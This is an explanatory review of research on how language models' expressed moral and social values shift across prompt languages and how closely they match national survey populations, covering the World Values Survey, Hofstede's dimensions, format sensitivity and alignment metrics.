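# Cross-lingual and cross-cultural inconsistency in language models' moral and social values

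## How values are measured in people and in language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. People use these models in dozens of languages, and the same model can answer the same moral or social question differently when the language changes. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes one such case. A man's pregnant girlfriend is recovering from an addiction, and the two have been together for only six months. His wealthy parents will not help her financially until she takes a paternity test. The model's verdict goes against the parents when the story is in English, but in their favour when the researchers use a standard Chinese translation.

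A model could give these two verdicts if it had two moral outlooks, one unstable outlook, or none. The term "expressed values" therefore refers to the values that a model's answers reflect, whether or not the model holds them inwardly. The Chinese verdict also does not show what people in China think about paternity tests, which can only be learned from data on people. Researchers who study language models mostly take such data from social scientists, along with the questionnaires, which were designed only for human respondents.

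### Where a model's answers come from

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each next word in a very large body of text (strictly, each next "token", which is a word or a piece of one). It picks up attitudes along with grammar and facts, without anyone writing opinions into it, because to predict how a text about divorce or about duty to one's parents will continue, it has to capture what the writers of such texts tend to say.

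Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically instructions paired with good answers. It turns a program that continues text into one that responds to requests. In preference tuning, human or AI raters compare candidate answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Values enter more openly at this stage because the raters follow guidelines. Labat, Ollion and Yvon point out in *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) that raters for most datasets of this kind are told to favour "harmless" answers, and that one influential definition of harm covers social harm and damage to the environment.

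English dominates the pretraining text largely because it is the most common language online, as Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues note in *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2025). Its exact share is hard to establish because developers disclose little about their data. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté infer English's dominance partly from how much better models often perform in English than in other languages. The kind of text also varies. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) suggests that professional writing may make up an outsized share of the data in some languages, and such writing may carry different values from casual talk. Many studies find that models given no cultural instruction answer more like people in Western countries, a tendency known as the Western default. Researchers have not settled how much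 each training stage contributes to it.

### Instruments built for people

The World Values Survey (WVS) is one of the surveys that researchers most often give to language models. Since 1981, its national teams have questioned people about religion, family, work, politics and morals in waves of about five years. The latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and contains 294 questions, some with two possible answers and others with a scale of up to ten points. In one block, respondents rate how justifiable acts such as abortion or casual sex are, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always"). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) counts 66 countries and regions in that wave, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a country's population. Researchers often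 combine the WVS with its sister project, the European Values Study, which brings the total to 92 countries, according to *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025).

The standard criticism of the WVS is that people in two countries may give different answers because they understood the questions differently. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that the German questionnaire translates "having casual sex" as sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, while the Arabic one translates it as sex outside a formal, marital relationship. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), native speakers checked the questionnaires against the English original and reported that several important questions were missing from the Mandarin version. Translation problems affect both sides of a comparison between models and people, because the translated question is used to prompt the model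 and to collect the human data. If a model is stricter about casual sex in Arabic than in English, the wording may account for part of the difference.

Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condensed the survey into a map. As *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recounts, they applied factor analysis to a subset of the WVS questions. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds answers which rise and fall together and replaces them with a single score. It gave them two axes:

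- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** At the traditional end, people give great weight to religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** At the survival end, people put economic and physical security first; at the other end come tolerance, trust in strangers and a say in public decisions.

Each country becomes a single point on the map, which critics say hides the range of opinion within it. Placing a language model on the map raises another problem, because an axis is meaningful only if people who agree with one of the statements behind it also tend to agree with the others, and a model's answers may not follow the same pattern. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) examines how answers to different questions correlate, in addition to comparing them one at a time.

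The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede arrived at a different set of dimensions. The current version of his questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, has 24 questions and yields six scores per country:

| Dimension | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Individualism versus collectivism | How far people belong to groups and feel responsible for them |
| Power distance | How far people with less power accept and expect inequality |
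| Uncertainty avoidance | How uneasy people are in unknown situations |
| Motivation towards achievement and success (formerly "masculinity") | Competition and distinction, as against care for others and quality of life |
| Long-term versus short-term orientation | Perseverance for the future, as against tradition and social norms |
| Indulgence versus restraint | How freely people may follow their desires |

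In the revised scores that Kharchenko and colleagues use, the Netherlands is at 100 on individualism and the United States is at 60. Critics have long objected to the data because Hofstede began with employees of one large international company, who are a poor sample of any nation. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté add that some of the questions have little to do with values (one asks how often the respondent feels nervous or tense) and that the scoring formula contains a constant that the published country data do not report. Researchers can therefore compare the pattern of a model's scores with the pattern across countries, but not the absolute numbers.

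Proponents of moral foundations theory, among them the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, hold that people judge right and wrong by a handful of distinct concerns, which societies weigh differently. The newer version of their questionnaire, MFQ-2, measures six: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity. In the paternity-test case, Li and colleagues interpreted the English verdict as prioritizing equality and the Chinese one as prioritizing loyalty.

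Researchers disagree about whether these six are the right units. The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. Li and colleagues had a more practical problem with authority, because a single score combined obedience to parents with loyalty to an employer or the state. Their English-language dilemmas, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, mostly involve families, while the Chinese ones mostly involve institutions. When Li and colleagues split the authority score in two, the scores predicted the models' verdicts better.

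The literature also uses the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced it in 2010 to warn that psychologists were drawing conclusions about humanity from a narrow set of societies. It is a label for populations, not a measure. A common complaint is that it groups together properties that a society can have separately. Japan, for example, has all of them except being Western. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that model answers leaned toward the values of Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States.

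Nearly all of these studies use countries to represent cultures. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté call this a "gross simplification" but do it anyway because they think a broad view can still be useful. Studies that prompt models in several languages simplify further by matching each language to a country. Researchers pair Arabic with Egypt (or, for Hofstede's scores, with the Arab countries as a bloc), Hindi with India and English with the United States, although English is also widely spoken in Singapore. Kharchenko and colleagues left out Spanish and Arabic because each is spoken in several countries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) takes a different approach, using the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, to compare models with individuals by social background as well as by country.

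### Consistency and alignment

Once researchers have human data, they can assess a model's answers in two ways. Cross-lingual consistency is how far a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Cultural alignment is how closely its answers match those of a stated human population. The two can conflict. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, speakers of language A average 8 and speakers of language B average 3. A model that gives the same answer in both languages cannot match both averages.

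| Model's answer in A | Model's answer in B | Gap between its answers | Total distance from the speakers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 | Consistent, fits only A |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | Inconsistent, fits both |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 | Neither consistent nor aligned |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Consistent, fits neither |

The conflict is a matter of arithmetic. Write *h*<sub>A</sub> and *h*<sub>B</sub> for the speakers' averages and *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> for the model's answers. Then

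|*m*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>A</sub>| + |*m*<sub>B</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>| ≥ |*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>| − |*m*<sub>A</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>|.

For a perfectly consistent model, the last term is zero, so its errors add up to at least the distance between the two populations, which is five points here, whatever answer it gives. A model can fully satisfy both demands only where the populations agree. The third row is easy to mistake for the second, because a model whose answers change with the language may look culturally sensitive if no one checks the direction of the change.

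Measuring consistency requires no human data. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss referendum questions to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh and calculated the share of referendums on which all of a model's usable answers agreed. The share was 97.9% for GPT-5.4 and 50.0% for the Mistral model, but these figures don't measure how close the answers came to those of Swiss voters. To measure alignment, some researchers compute a distance, as in the table, and others compute a correlation across many questions. The choice affects the result, because a model that answers two points above the population on every question correlates perfectly with it even though none of its answers match.

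In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) justify expecting consistency across languages by comparing models with people, since a person fluent in several languages will answer translations of the same question similarly. That is roughly right, but psychologists have documented a "foreign-language effect", which Li and colleagues cite, in which bilingual people shift their moral judgments when they use a foreign language, often toward more utilitarian choices. Perfect consistency would therefore be a higher standard than people meet.

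### Forced choices, open questions and real conversations

Most of the evidence comes from forced-choice questions, where the model must pick an option or a number from a list. This format allows comparison with people who have answered the same items on the same scale, but it also influences the answer. Labat and colleagues put each five-option question to their models in eight languages, in all 120 possible orders of the options, with small changes to the symbols and to the last character of the prompt, for a total of 5,760 versions per question. Even the most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most frequent answer in only 59% of the versions on average, compared with 20% expected by chance. To separate the effect of language from the effects of format, they calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing the prompt's language reduces uncertainty about the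 answer.

Models also fail in ways that human respondents do not. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked GPT-4 how important leisure time is in its life. It sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all", explaining in the latter case that an artificial intelligence needs no leisure. They discarded every answer obtained without an instruction to reply as a human. Refusals can also distort comparisons because they vary by language. Even with that instruction, GPT-3.5, now an old model, gave usable answers to 68% of the prompts in English and 38% in Russian.

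In Japanese, answering "yes" to "Did he not lie?" normally means that he did not lie, while in English it often means that he did. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) tests how far such differences in answering are mistaken for differences in moral judgment. It uses the same stories in six languages and varies the form of the question, the limits on the answer and the rule for interpreting the reply.

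Open-ended questions let the model answer in its own words, which is closer to how people use it. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked three models both open-ended and agree-or-disagree questions in six languages, with human translators and three repetitions of each question. In Piper (2025), *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, the agree-or-disagree answers were much the same across languages, and the differences appeared mainly in the open-ended ones. Asked which qualities children should learn at home, ChatGPT put good manners first in Chinese and tolerance and respect for others first in English. Culture may not explain this difference, because DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese. Piper concludes that random variation is often mistaken for cultural difference, and three repetitions per question would make such variation hard to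 rule out. Free-text answers also have to be coded before they can be counted, and the coder may introduce bias. As a compromise between open-ended and agree-or-disagree questions, Kharchenko and colleagues describe a realistic dilemma, such as whether to take a medicine that protects one's family but makes one's own life miserable, and then tell the model to choose a side.

A third approach is to observe real use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 distinct values stated or demonstrated in the replies of Anthropic's Claude models across hundreds of thousands of conversations. Anthropic's study of July 2026 reduced these to 339 and looked for them in 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, all about subjective tasks. With this approach, researchers don't have to invent dilemmas or force answers, but they can't control what users ask. People who write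 in Hindi may want different things from people who write in Russian, so Anthropic adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. A Claude model labelled the values in other Claude models' replies, so a bias in how it read a given language would look like a difference in values. No human population has answered the same requests, so this kind of data can show whether a model's expressed values change with the language, but not whether they move toward the values of the people who speak it.

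## The same questionnaire in several languages

If a model agrees with a statement in English and disagrees with its Russian translation, the language is only one possible cause. Models also change their answers in English when researchers reorder the options, label them with numbers instead of letters, or replace a single word in the question. Researchers who ask each question only once per language cannot tell these causes apart.

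### Early tests

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, tested masked-word models, an older type that fills in a missing word instead of replying to a request. They turned questions from Hofstede's survey and the WVS into statements with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and translated them into 13 languages, most of them spoken mainly in one country. The model had to supply a word such as "important" or "unimportant". According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, the three models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) gave significantly different answers in different languages, but the differences did not correspond to those in the human surveys. Other researchers repeated the experiment with mT5 and again found large effects of language and only weak correlations with people's answers.

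Two years later, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* reported a more favourable result with larger models. Moore, Deshpande and Yang used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on controversial and uncontroversial topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan. They measured how far the probabilities a model gave to the answer options in the four languages lay from their common centre. On this measure, zero means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal between two options. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were relatively consistent across translations and paraphrases, but less so on controversial topics. Llama 3, for instance, was more than twice as consistent across related questions when the topic was uncontroversial.

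Moore and colleagues also reported that large models were at least as consistent as people, but they didn't compare the two across languages. Their 165 human participants answered only in English, because people who speak several of the languages were hard to recruit. The translations are also a reason for caution, because GPT-4 produced all of them, and a machine translation that follows its source closely may be more like the original than a human translation would be.

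### Answers that change within one language

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to questionnaire studies. It used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The researchers gave ten models these options without insisting that they choose one. Zephyr and all four GPT models gave at most one usable answer each, and the most compliant model gave usable answers to only 76% of the statements. Of 100 unusable replies that the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 presented arguments for both sides.

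Ten of the twelve earlier studies that used this quiz added an instruction to force a choice. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes no side by default, the side it picks when forced is poor evidence of its values. They also asked for the model's opinion in ten nearly identical ways and found that the answers depended on the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Rephrasing the prompt could move each model further across the quiz's political map than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

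The results changed again when the models answered in free text. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement moved in the opposite direction, so at least one of the two formats must push models toward agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the statement. These models are old, and the paper suggests that later ones might be more consistent.

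Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions for which they had answers from 15 countries, then reversed the order of the options and asked for the option's number instead of its text, neither of which changes a question's meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the countries was 0.114. The format changes often moved a model's answers by more than that, so they could make its answers look like those of a different country.

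They then looked at decisions instead of stated opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters so that each pair differed along one of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualist versus collectivist, and the five models judged which applicant they preferred. The models' preferences shifted when they had to rate the letters one at a time instead of side by side, and when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager. The largest shift was in preferences between long-term and short-term orientation, when the prompt asked for reasons before the rating.

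Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues reproduced a ranking of countries using a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. The model may have learned to give the safe answer when one is available, so this doesn't prove that it is impartial. A study that used only one of the scales would have missed that the result depends on the scale.

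None of these experiments varied the language, so they bear on the cross-lingual question only indirectly. A format effect distorts a comparison between languages only if its strength differs between them. For example, a model that favours the first option in Czech but not in English will appear to have different values in the two languages, even if the only difference is in how it picks from lists. Researchers can control for this by varying the format within every language and checking whether a difference between languages remains.

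### Polyglots and multitudes

Labat and colleagues gave models the same questionnaire in eight European languages to compare two hypotheses. A "polyglot" model would give the same answer in every language, while a "multitude" would behave like a collection of monolingual models, each with its own values. For the multitude hypothesis to hold, answers must differ between languages and also be consistent within each one.

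The questions come from the European Values Study, whose human translators prepared them for interviews with people. Labat and colleagues matched 142 of them across Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and used the 24 that have five answer options, including a neutral one. Each question has 5,760 versions, 720 per language. The researchers first tried ten questions on more than thirty models with publicly available parameters. Only seven models gave their most frequent answer in more than 40% of the versions, twice the rate expected by chance, and the researchers tried the other 14 questions only on those seven. For each version, they recorded a single answer, the option whose letter or number the model rated most probable as the next token, without having the model write a response.

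To summarise the answers, write *p*<sub>i</sub> for the share of versions in which the model chooses option *i*. Plurality agreement is the share of the most frequent answer:

PPA = max *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Shannon entropy also takes into account how the remaining answers are spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>.

Entropy is zero bits if a model always gives the same answer and log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.32 bits if it gives all five answers equally often. To measure how much of the spread is due to language, Labat and colleagues subtract the average within-language entropy from the overall entropy. The difference is the mutual information between language and answer.

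An invented example shows why all three numbers are necessary. A model answers ten versions of a question in language A and ten in language B, each time with either "agree" or "disagree".

| Pattern | Agree/disagree in A | Agree/disagree in B | Plurality agreement | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 10/0 | 10/0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Multitude | 10/0 | 0/10 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
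| Sensitive to format only | 5/5 | 5/5 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8/2 | 4/6 | 60% | 0.97 | 0.12 |

In the mixed case, 12 of the 20 answers are "agree", so plurality agreement is 60% and the entropy is −0.6 log<sub>2</sub> 0.6 − 0.4 log<sub>2</sub> 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits. The entropy is 0.72 bits within language A and 0.97 within language B, an average of 0.85. Knowing the language therefore removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, which is the mutual information. The multitude and the model that reacts only to format have the same plurality agreement and entropy, and only mutual information distinguishes them.

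Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the most consistent model, with 59% plurality agreement. Part of the variation in its answers is between "agree" and "agree strongly", which hardly counts as a change of position. When Labat and colleagues merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree, the figure rose to 77%. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was close behind, with 59% before merging and 73% after. Merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. A model that picks at random among the five original options falls into the merged "agree" category 40% of the time and "disagree" another 40%, so 40% is the fair baseline (the paper lists 35%).

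On the merged scale, knowing the language reduced uncertainty by between 0.19 bits (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct) and 0.35 bits (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). The models' overall entropies range from 0.84 to 1.15 bits, so language accounts for roughly a sixth to a third of each model's inconsistency. Knowing the order of the options reduced uncertainty by 0.21 to 0.26 bits, while the choice of letters or numbers and the last character of the prompt hardly mattered.

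Labat and colleagues conclude that language is the most informative of the four factors, but that ranking depends on how they normalise the figures. They divide by a quantity that grows with the number of values a factor can take. There are 120 option orders but only eight languages, so the division lowers the score for order relative to language. Without it, order scores higher than language in four of the seven models. The unadjusted comparison is biased towards order, however, because each order covers only 48 versions and chance patterns inflate its score. A safer conclusion is that language and option order matter about equally.

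One model that failed the screening, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before instruction training, gave answers that depended heavily on the order of the options (0.93 bits) and almost not at all on the language (0.015 bits). Researchers who used one fixed order could have concluded that it was highly consistent across languages, when it was mostly choosing by position. This might help explain why Moore and colleagues found models more consistent before fine-tuning than after, while Labat and colleagues found the reverse. However, Moore and colleagues noticed an order bias only in their smaller models.

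### Which questions divide the languages

Averages over 24 questions don't show most of what Labat and colleagues found. The table gives entropy and mutual information for eight questions, averaged over the seven models and calculated on the merged scale. For the two largest models, it also shows in how many of the eight languages the most frequent answer was agree, neutral or disagree.

| Statement (shortened) | Entropy | Mutual information | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
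|---|---|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 1.31 | 0.56 | 7/0/1 | 3/4/1 |
| Adult children should care for a seriously ill parent | 1.24 | 0.43 | 8/0/0 | 5/2/1 |
| Work should come first, even at the cost of spare time | 1.34 | 0.39 | 2/3/3 | 0/3/5 |
| It is a duty to society to have children | 1.36 | 0.38 | 1/1/6 | 1/0/7 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 1.34 | 0.20 | 1/0/7 | 0/5/3 |
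| Same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 | 8/0/0 | 8/0/0 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.46 | 0.14 | 8/0/0 | 8/0/0 |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0/0/8 | 0/0/8 |

Language matters most for the four statements at the top, which all concern work or family duty. For the statement about jobs and talents, language accounts for more than half of Llama's entropy (0.53 of 0.94 bits). This is the multitude pattern, or close to it. The statement about exaggerated environmental claims produces just as much inconsistency overall, but language explains only a small part of it, and most of the variation comes from sensitivity to format. A researcher who asked each question only once per language might have reported a cultural difference for both.

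On the statements at the bottom of the table, the models answer consistently across languages, as a polyglot would. All seven rejected the statement about men's right to jobs in all eight languages. Labat and colleagues suspect that preference tuning made such answers consistent, because its raters guard against social and environmental harm, and that it left views on work and family more open to each language's influence.

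Even on the divisive questions, the difference between languages is often one of degree. Llama's most frequent answer about caring for a sick parent was "agree" in every language, but it gave that answer more reliably in some languages than in others. Labat and colleagues also count the preference for native-born workers among the topics that split languages, but their counts for the largest models don't seem to fit that description. Llama-3.1-70B agreed in seven languages that employers should put nationals before immigrants, while Qwen2.5-72B disagreed in seven, so the answers differed far more between the two models than between languages within either model. Answers to this question are also awkward to compare across languages because each country's version names its own nationals.

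### What the controls leave open

Labat and colleagues answer much of the objection about format. They used 120 orders, including the reversal that Khan and colleagues tested, and always offered a neutral option. Every language received the same set of variations, so sensitivity to these features could not by itself produce the split over jobs and talents.

The objection to forced choice still applies. Using the most probable option label as the model's answer is an extreme form of forced choice, because the model can't refuse, argue both sides or give reasons first. *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites research in which some models' most probable label disagreed with the answer they went on to write in more than half of cases. The language-specific answers that Labat and colleagues found may not appear in the same form in full replies.

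The lack of paraphrases is a more serious gap for the question of language, as Labat and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to use real survey questions, which have one wording per language, so their comparison of eight languages can't separate the effect of language from the effect of wording. If changing "thoughts" to "view" can reverse an answer in English, a Czech translator's choice between two words for "duty" could reverse one too. Varying the order of the options cannot reveal this, because the wording stays fixed in all 720 versions. A stronger test would use several independent human translations in each language and measure whether answers differ more between languages than between translations into the same language.

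The World Values Survey item on "casual sex" is narrower in German, where it refers to frequent changes of partner, and in Arabic, where it refers to sex outside marriage, than in English. A model that applied the same moral standard in every language could therefore give different answers. In an invented example, it might rate casual sex in general at 7 in English, frequent changes of partner at 5 in German and sex outside marriage at 6 in Arabic, on the survey's ten-point scale of how justifiable an act is. The model would seem more conservative in German and Arabic, although its standard was the same.

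The Vietnamese questionnaire has a less obvious problem. According to *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, native speakers who checked it flagged the item on working mothers, which says that children suffer when a mother spends "too much time" working. A person can agree with that without objecting to mothers having jobs. Such wordings tend to last because, as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* explains, the survey's organisers reuse old translations of repeated questions so that they can compare answers over time.

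How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants to measure. With the official translations, a model tested in a country's language responds to the same text as the people there, so comparing them is fair even if the German question is narrower than the English one. But that difference in wording makes it unfair to compare the model's German answers with its English ones. Researchers who make their own close translations from English can compare a model's answers across languages more fairly, but the model then answers a different question from the one that people in the country answered.

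### Newer models

The models that Labat and colleagues tested have at most 72 billion parameters and were no longer at the frontier when the study appeared. An informal test from March 2026 used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each model was prompted in four languages to score sensitive topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, with 20 samples per combination of model, language and topic.

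The scores still varied with the language. In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher ones to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Both large models gave homosexuality relatively high scores in Chinese, which doesn't fit a simple division between Western and non-Western languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the smaller Claude model, scored almost everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

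The larger models appeared more sensitive to language. The standard deviation of their scores across languages averaged 6.0 for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the smaller models. But with so few topics and only four languages, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), so the test is not evidence that the effect grows with model size.

Taking 20 samples averages out the considerable randomness in a model's replies. *LLMs and Cultural Values* repeated identical questions to ten models, with small changes in the settings, and the most common answer made up about 87% of the replies. But more samples cannot correct for the prompt's ambiguous wording. "Important" and "positive" are different properties, and "society" may suggest a different society in each language. A model could score Islam higher in Arabic because it takes the question to be about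 Arabic-speaking countries, where Islam is more important.

Some of the results match those of Labat and colleagues, despite the different models and method. Gender equality was among the most stable topics in both studies. Here, however, acceptance of homosexuality fell in Arabic, although it barely changed across the eight European languages. The agreement that Labat and colleagues found on same-sex parents may therefore partly reflect their choice of languages.

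## Model answers compared with national populations

In the informal test of March 2026, the models generally rated homosexuality lower in Arabic than in other languages. To find out whether this brought their answers closer to those of Arabic speakers, a researcher needs survey data from Arabic speakers and a rule for scoring how closely the two sets of answers match.

### Three ways to score a match

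The simplest score is the average gap between a model's answers and a country's average answers. Suppose people in a country average 2, 4 and 6 on three ten-point questions, and a model answers 7, 8 and 9. The gaps are 5, 4 and 3 points, so the average gap is 4, which is large on a scale from 1 to 10. The correlation between the two sets of answers is still 1, the maximum, because correlation measures only how closely they rise and fall together. A model can also have a small average gap and a low correlation.

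| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 6 | | |
| Permissive model | 7 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Reversed model | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Model that always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.3 | undefined |

The reversed model has half the permissive model's average gap but ranks the three acts in the opposite order from the people. The model that always answers 4 has the smallest gap, although its answers carry no information about which acts these people find more or less acceptable. A researcher needs the gap to tell whether local users would find a model too permissive, and the correlation to tell whether it has learned their society's priorities.

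Both scores reduce a population to its averages. If half a country answers 1 and the other half answers 10, the average is 5.5, and a model that alternates between 5 and 6 matches it perfectly even though nobody in the country gave either answer. A third kind of score avoids this by comparing the shares of people who chose each option. Write *p*<sub>i</sub> for the model's share on option *i*, *q*<sub>i</sub> for the population's share and *m*<sub>i</sub> for the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is

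*D* = √( ½ Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*q*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>) ).

The score is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Its weakness is that it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 10, a model that always answers 9 gets the same score as one that always answers 1.

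### The first global comparisons

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the distance between distributions. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions in a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA, 2,203 of them from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They then recorded the probability that one Anthropic model gave to each option. Its similarity to a country was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. They tried three kinds of prompt:

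- **Default.** The model received each question as written. Its answers came closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.
- **Cross-national.** The prompt asked how someone from a named country would respond. The answers moved toward the country named.
- **Linguistic.** The model received the question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish with no other cue. Its answers did not move toward the speakers of those languages. Even in Russian, they stayed closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia.

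Asking the model to answer as someone from a particular country shifted its answers more crudely than the scores indicate. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1% called it acceptable. When the prompt asked for a Russian's answer, the model put 73.9% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable", citing traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Naming a nationality can also produce a different answer from translating the question. A majority of Turkish respondents (57%) wanted the government to be able to prevent public calls for violent protest. The model gave that answer when an English prompt asked about Turks, but chose free speech when the question was in Turkish.

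The North Americans who gave most of the human feedback do not seem to be the main cause of this model's Western default. Durmus and colleagues were surprised to find that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. The pretraining text, most of which was in English, may help explain the default. Anthropic also trained the model on written principles, though some of these encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

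In the same year, *Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared language models with people on large cross-cultural datasets. On cognitive tasks, the models performed most like people from WEIRD societies, and the resemblance fell with distance from those societies (*r* = −0.70). Distance statistically accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (*r*² = 0.49). Joseph Henrich, a co-author, described the comparison in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?* (2023). The comparison covered the World Values Survey and other psychological measures, and places culturally further from the United States had lower correlations with GPT.

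Atari and colleagues also found that the models' responses to psychological measures were an outlier among the human data. A model's answers can therefore be closer to those of Americans than to those of Egyptians and still differ from both. Models can also give inaccurate estimates for the populations their answers most resemble. A later study, reported by PsyPost, collected 103,680 model estimates of how strongly people in different countries hold six moral concerns. The models consistently overestimated these concerns in Western countries such as the United States and Canada.

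### Whether better language skills bring a better match

If poor command of a language caused the mismatch, the mismatch should shrink as models improve. Jonathan Rystrøm, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale tested this in *Multilingual != Multicultural* with English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying people on a topic and write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. The language of the prompt was the only hint about where those people lived. GPT-3.5 then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. The researchers ranked the topics by the share of replies in favour and correlated this ranking with the one from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study.

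*Multilingual != Multicultural* compares three sizes of Google's Gemma model and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), measuring language ability by scores on standard tests in each language. Among the Gemma models, better language ability was associated with better cultural alignment in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English. The relationship was close to zero in Danish, positive but not statistically significant in Portuguese, and significantly negative in Dutch. With three models per family, each trend rests on very few points, so the Dutch result is weak evidence that better language ability makes cultural alignment worse, but it does count against the idea that alignment improves automatically. The paper's published version adds a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent.

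The best alignment of any model was about 0.4. Most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95 on a slightly different measure, so the models matched their target populations less well than most of these countries match one another. Part of this shortfall is noise in the models' answers. When the researchers repeated questions with varied prompts, a model's answers agreed with each other less than repeated samples of human respondents do. A model's self-consistency predicted its alignment better than its language ability did.

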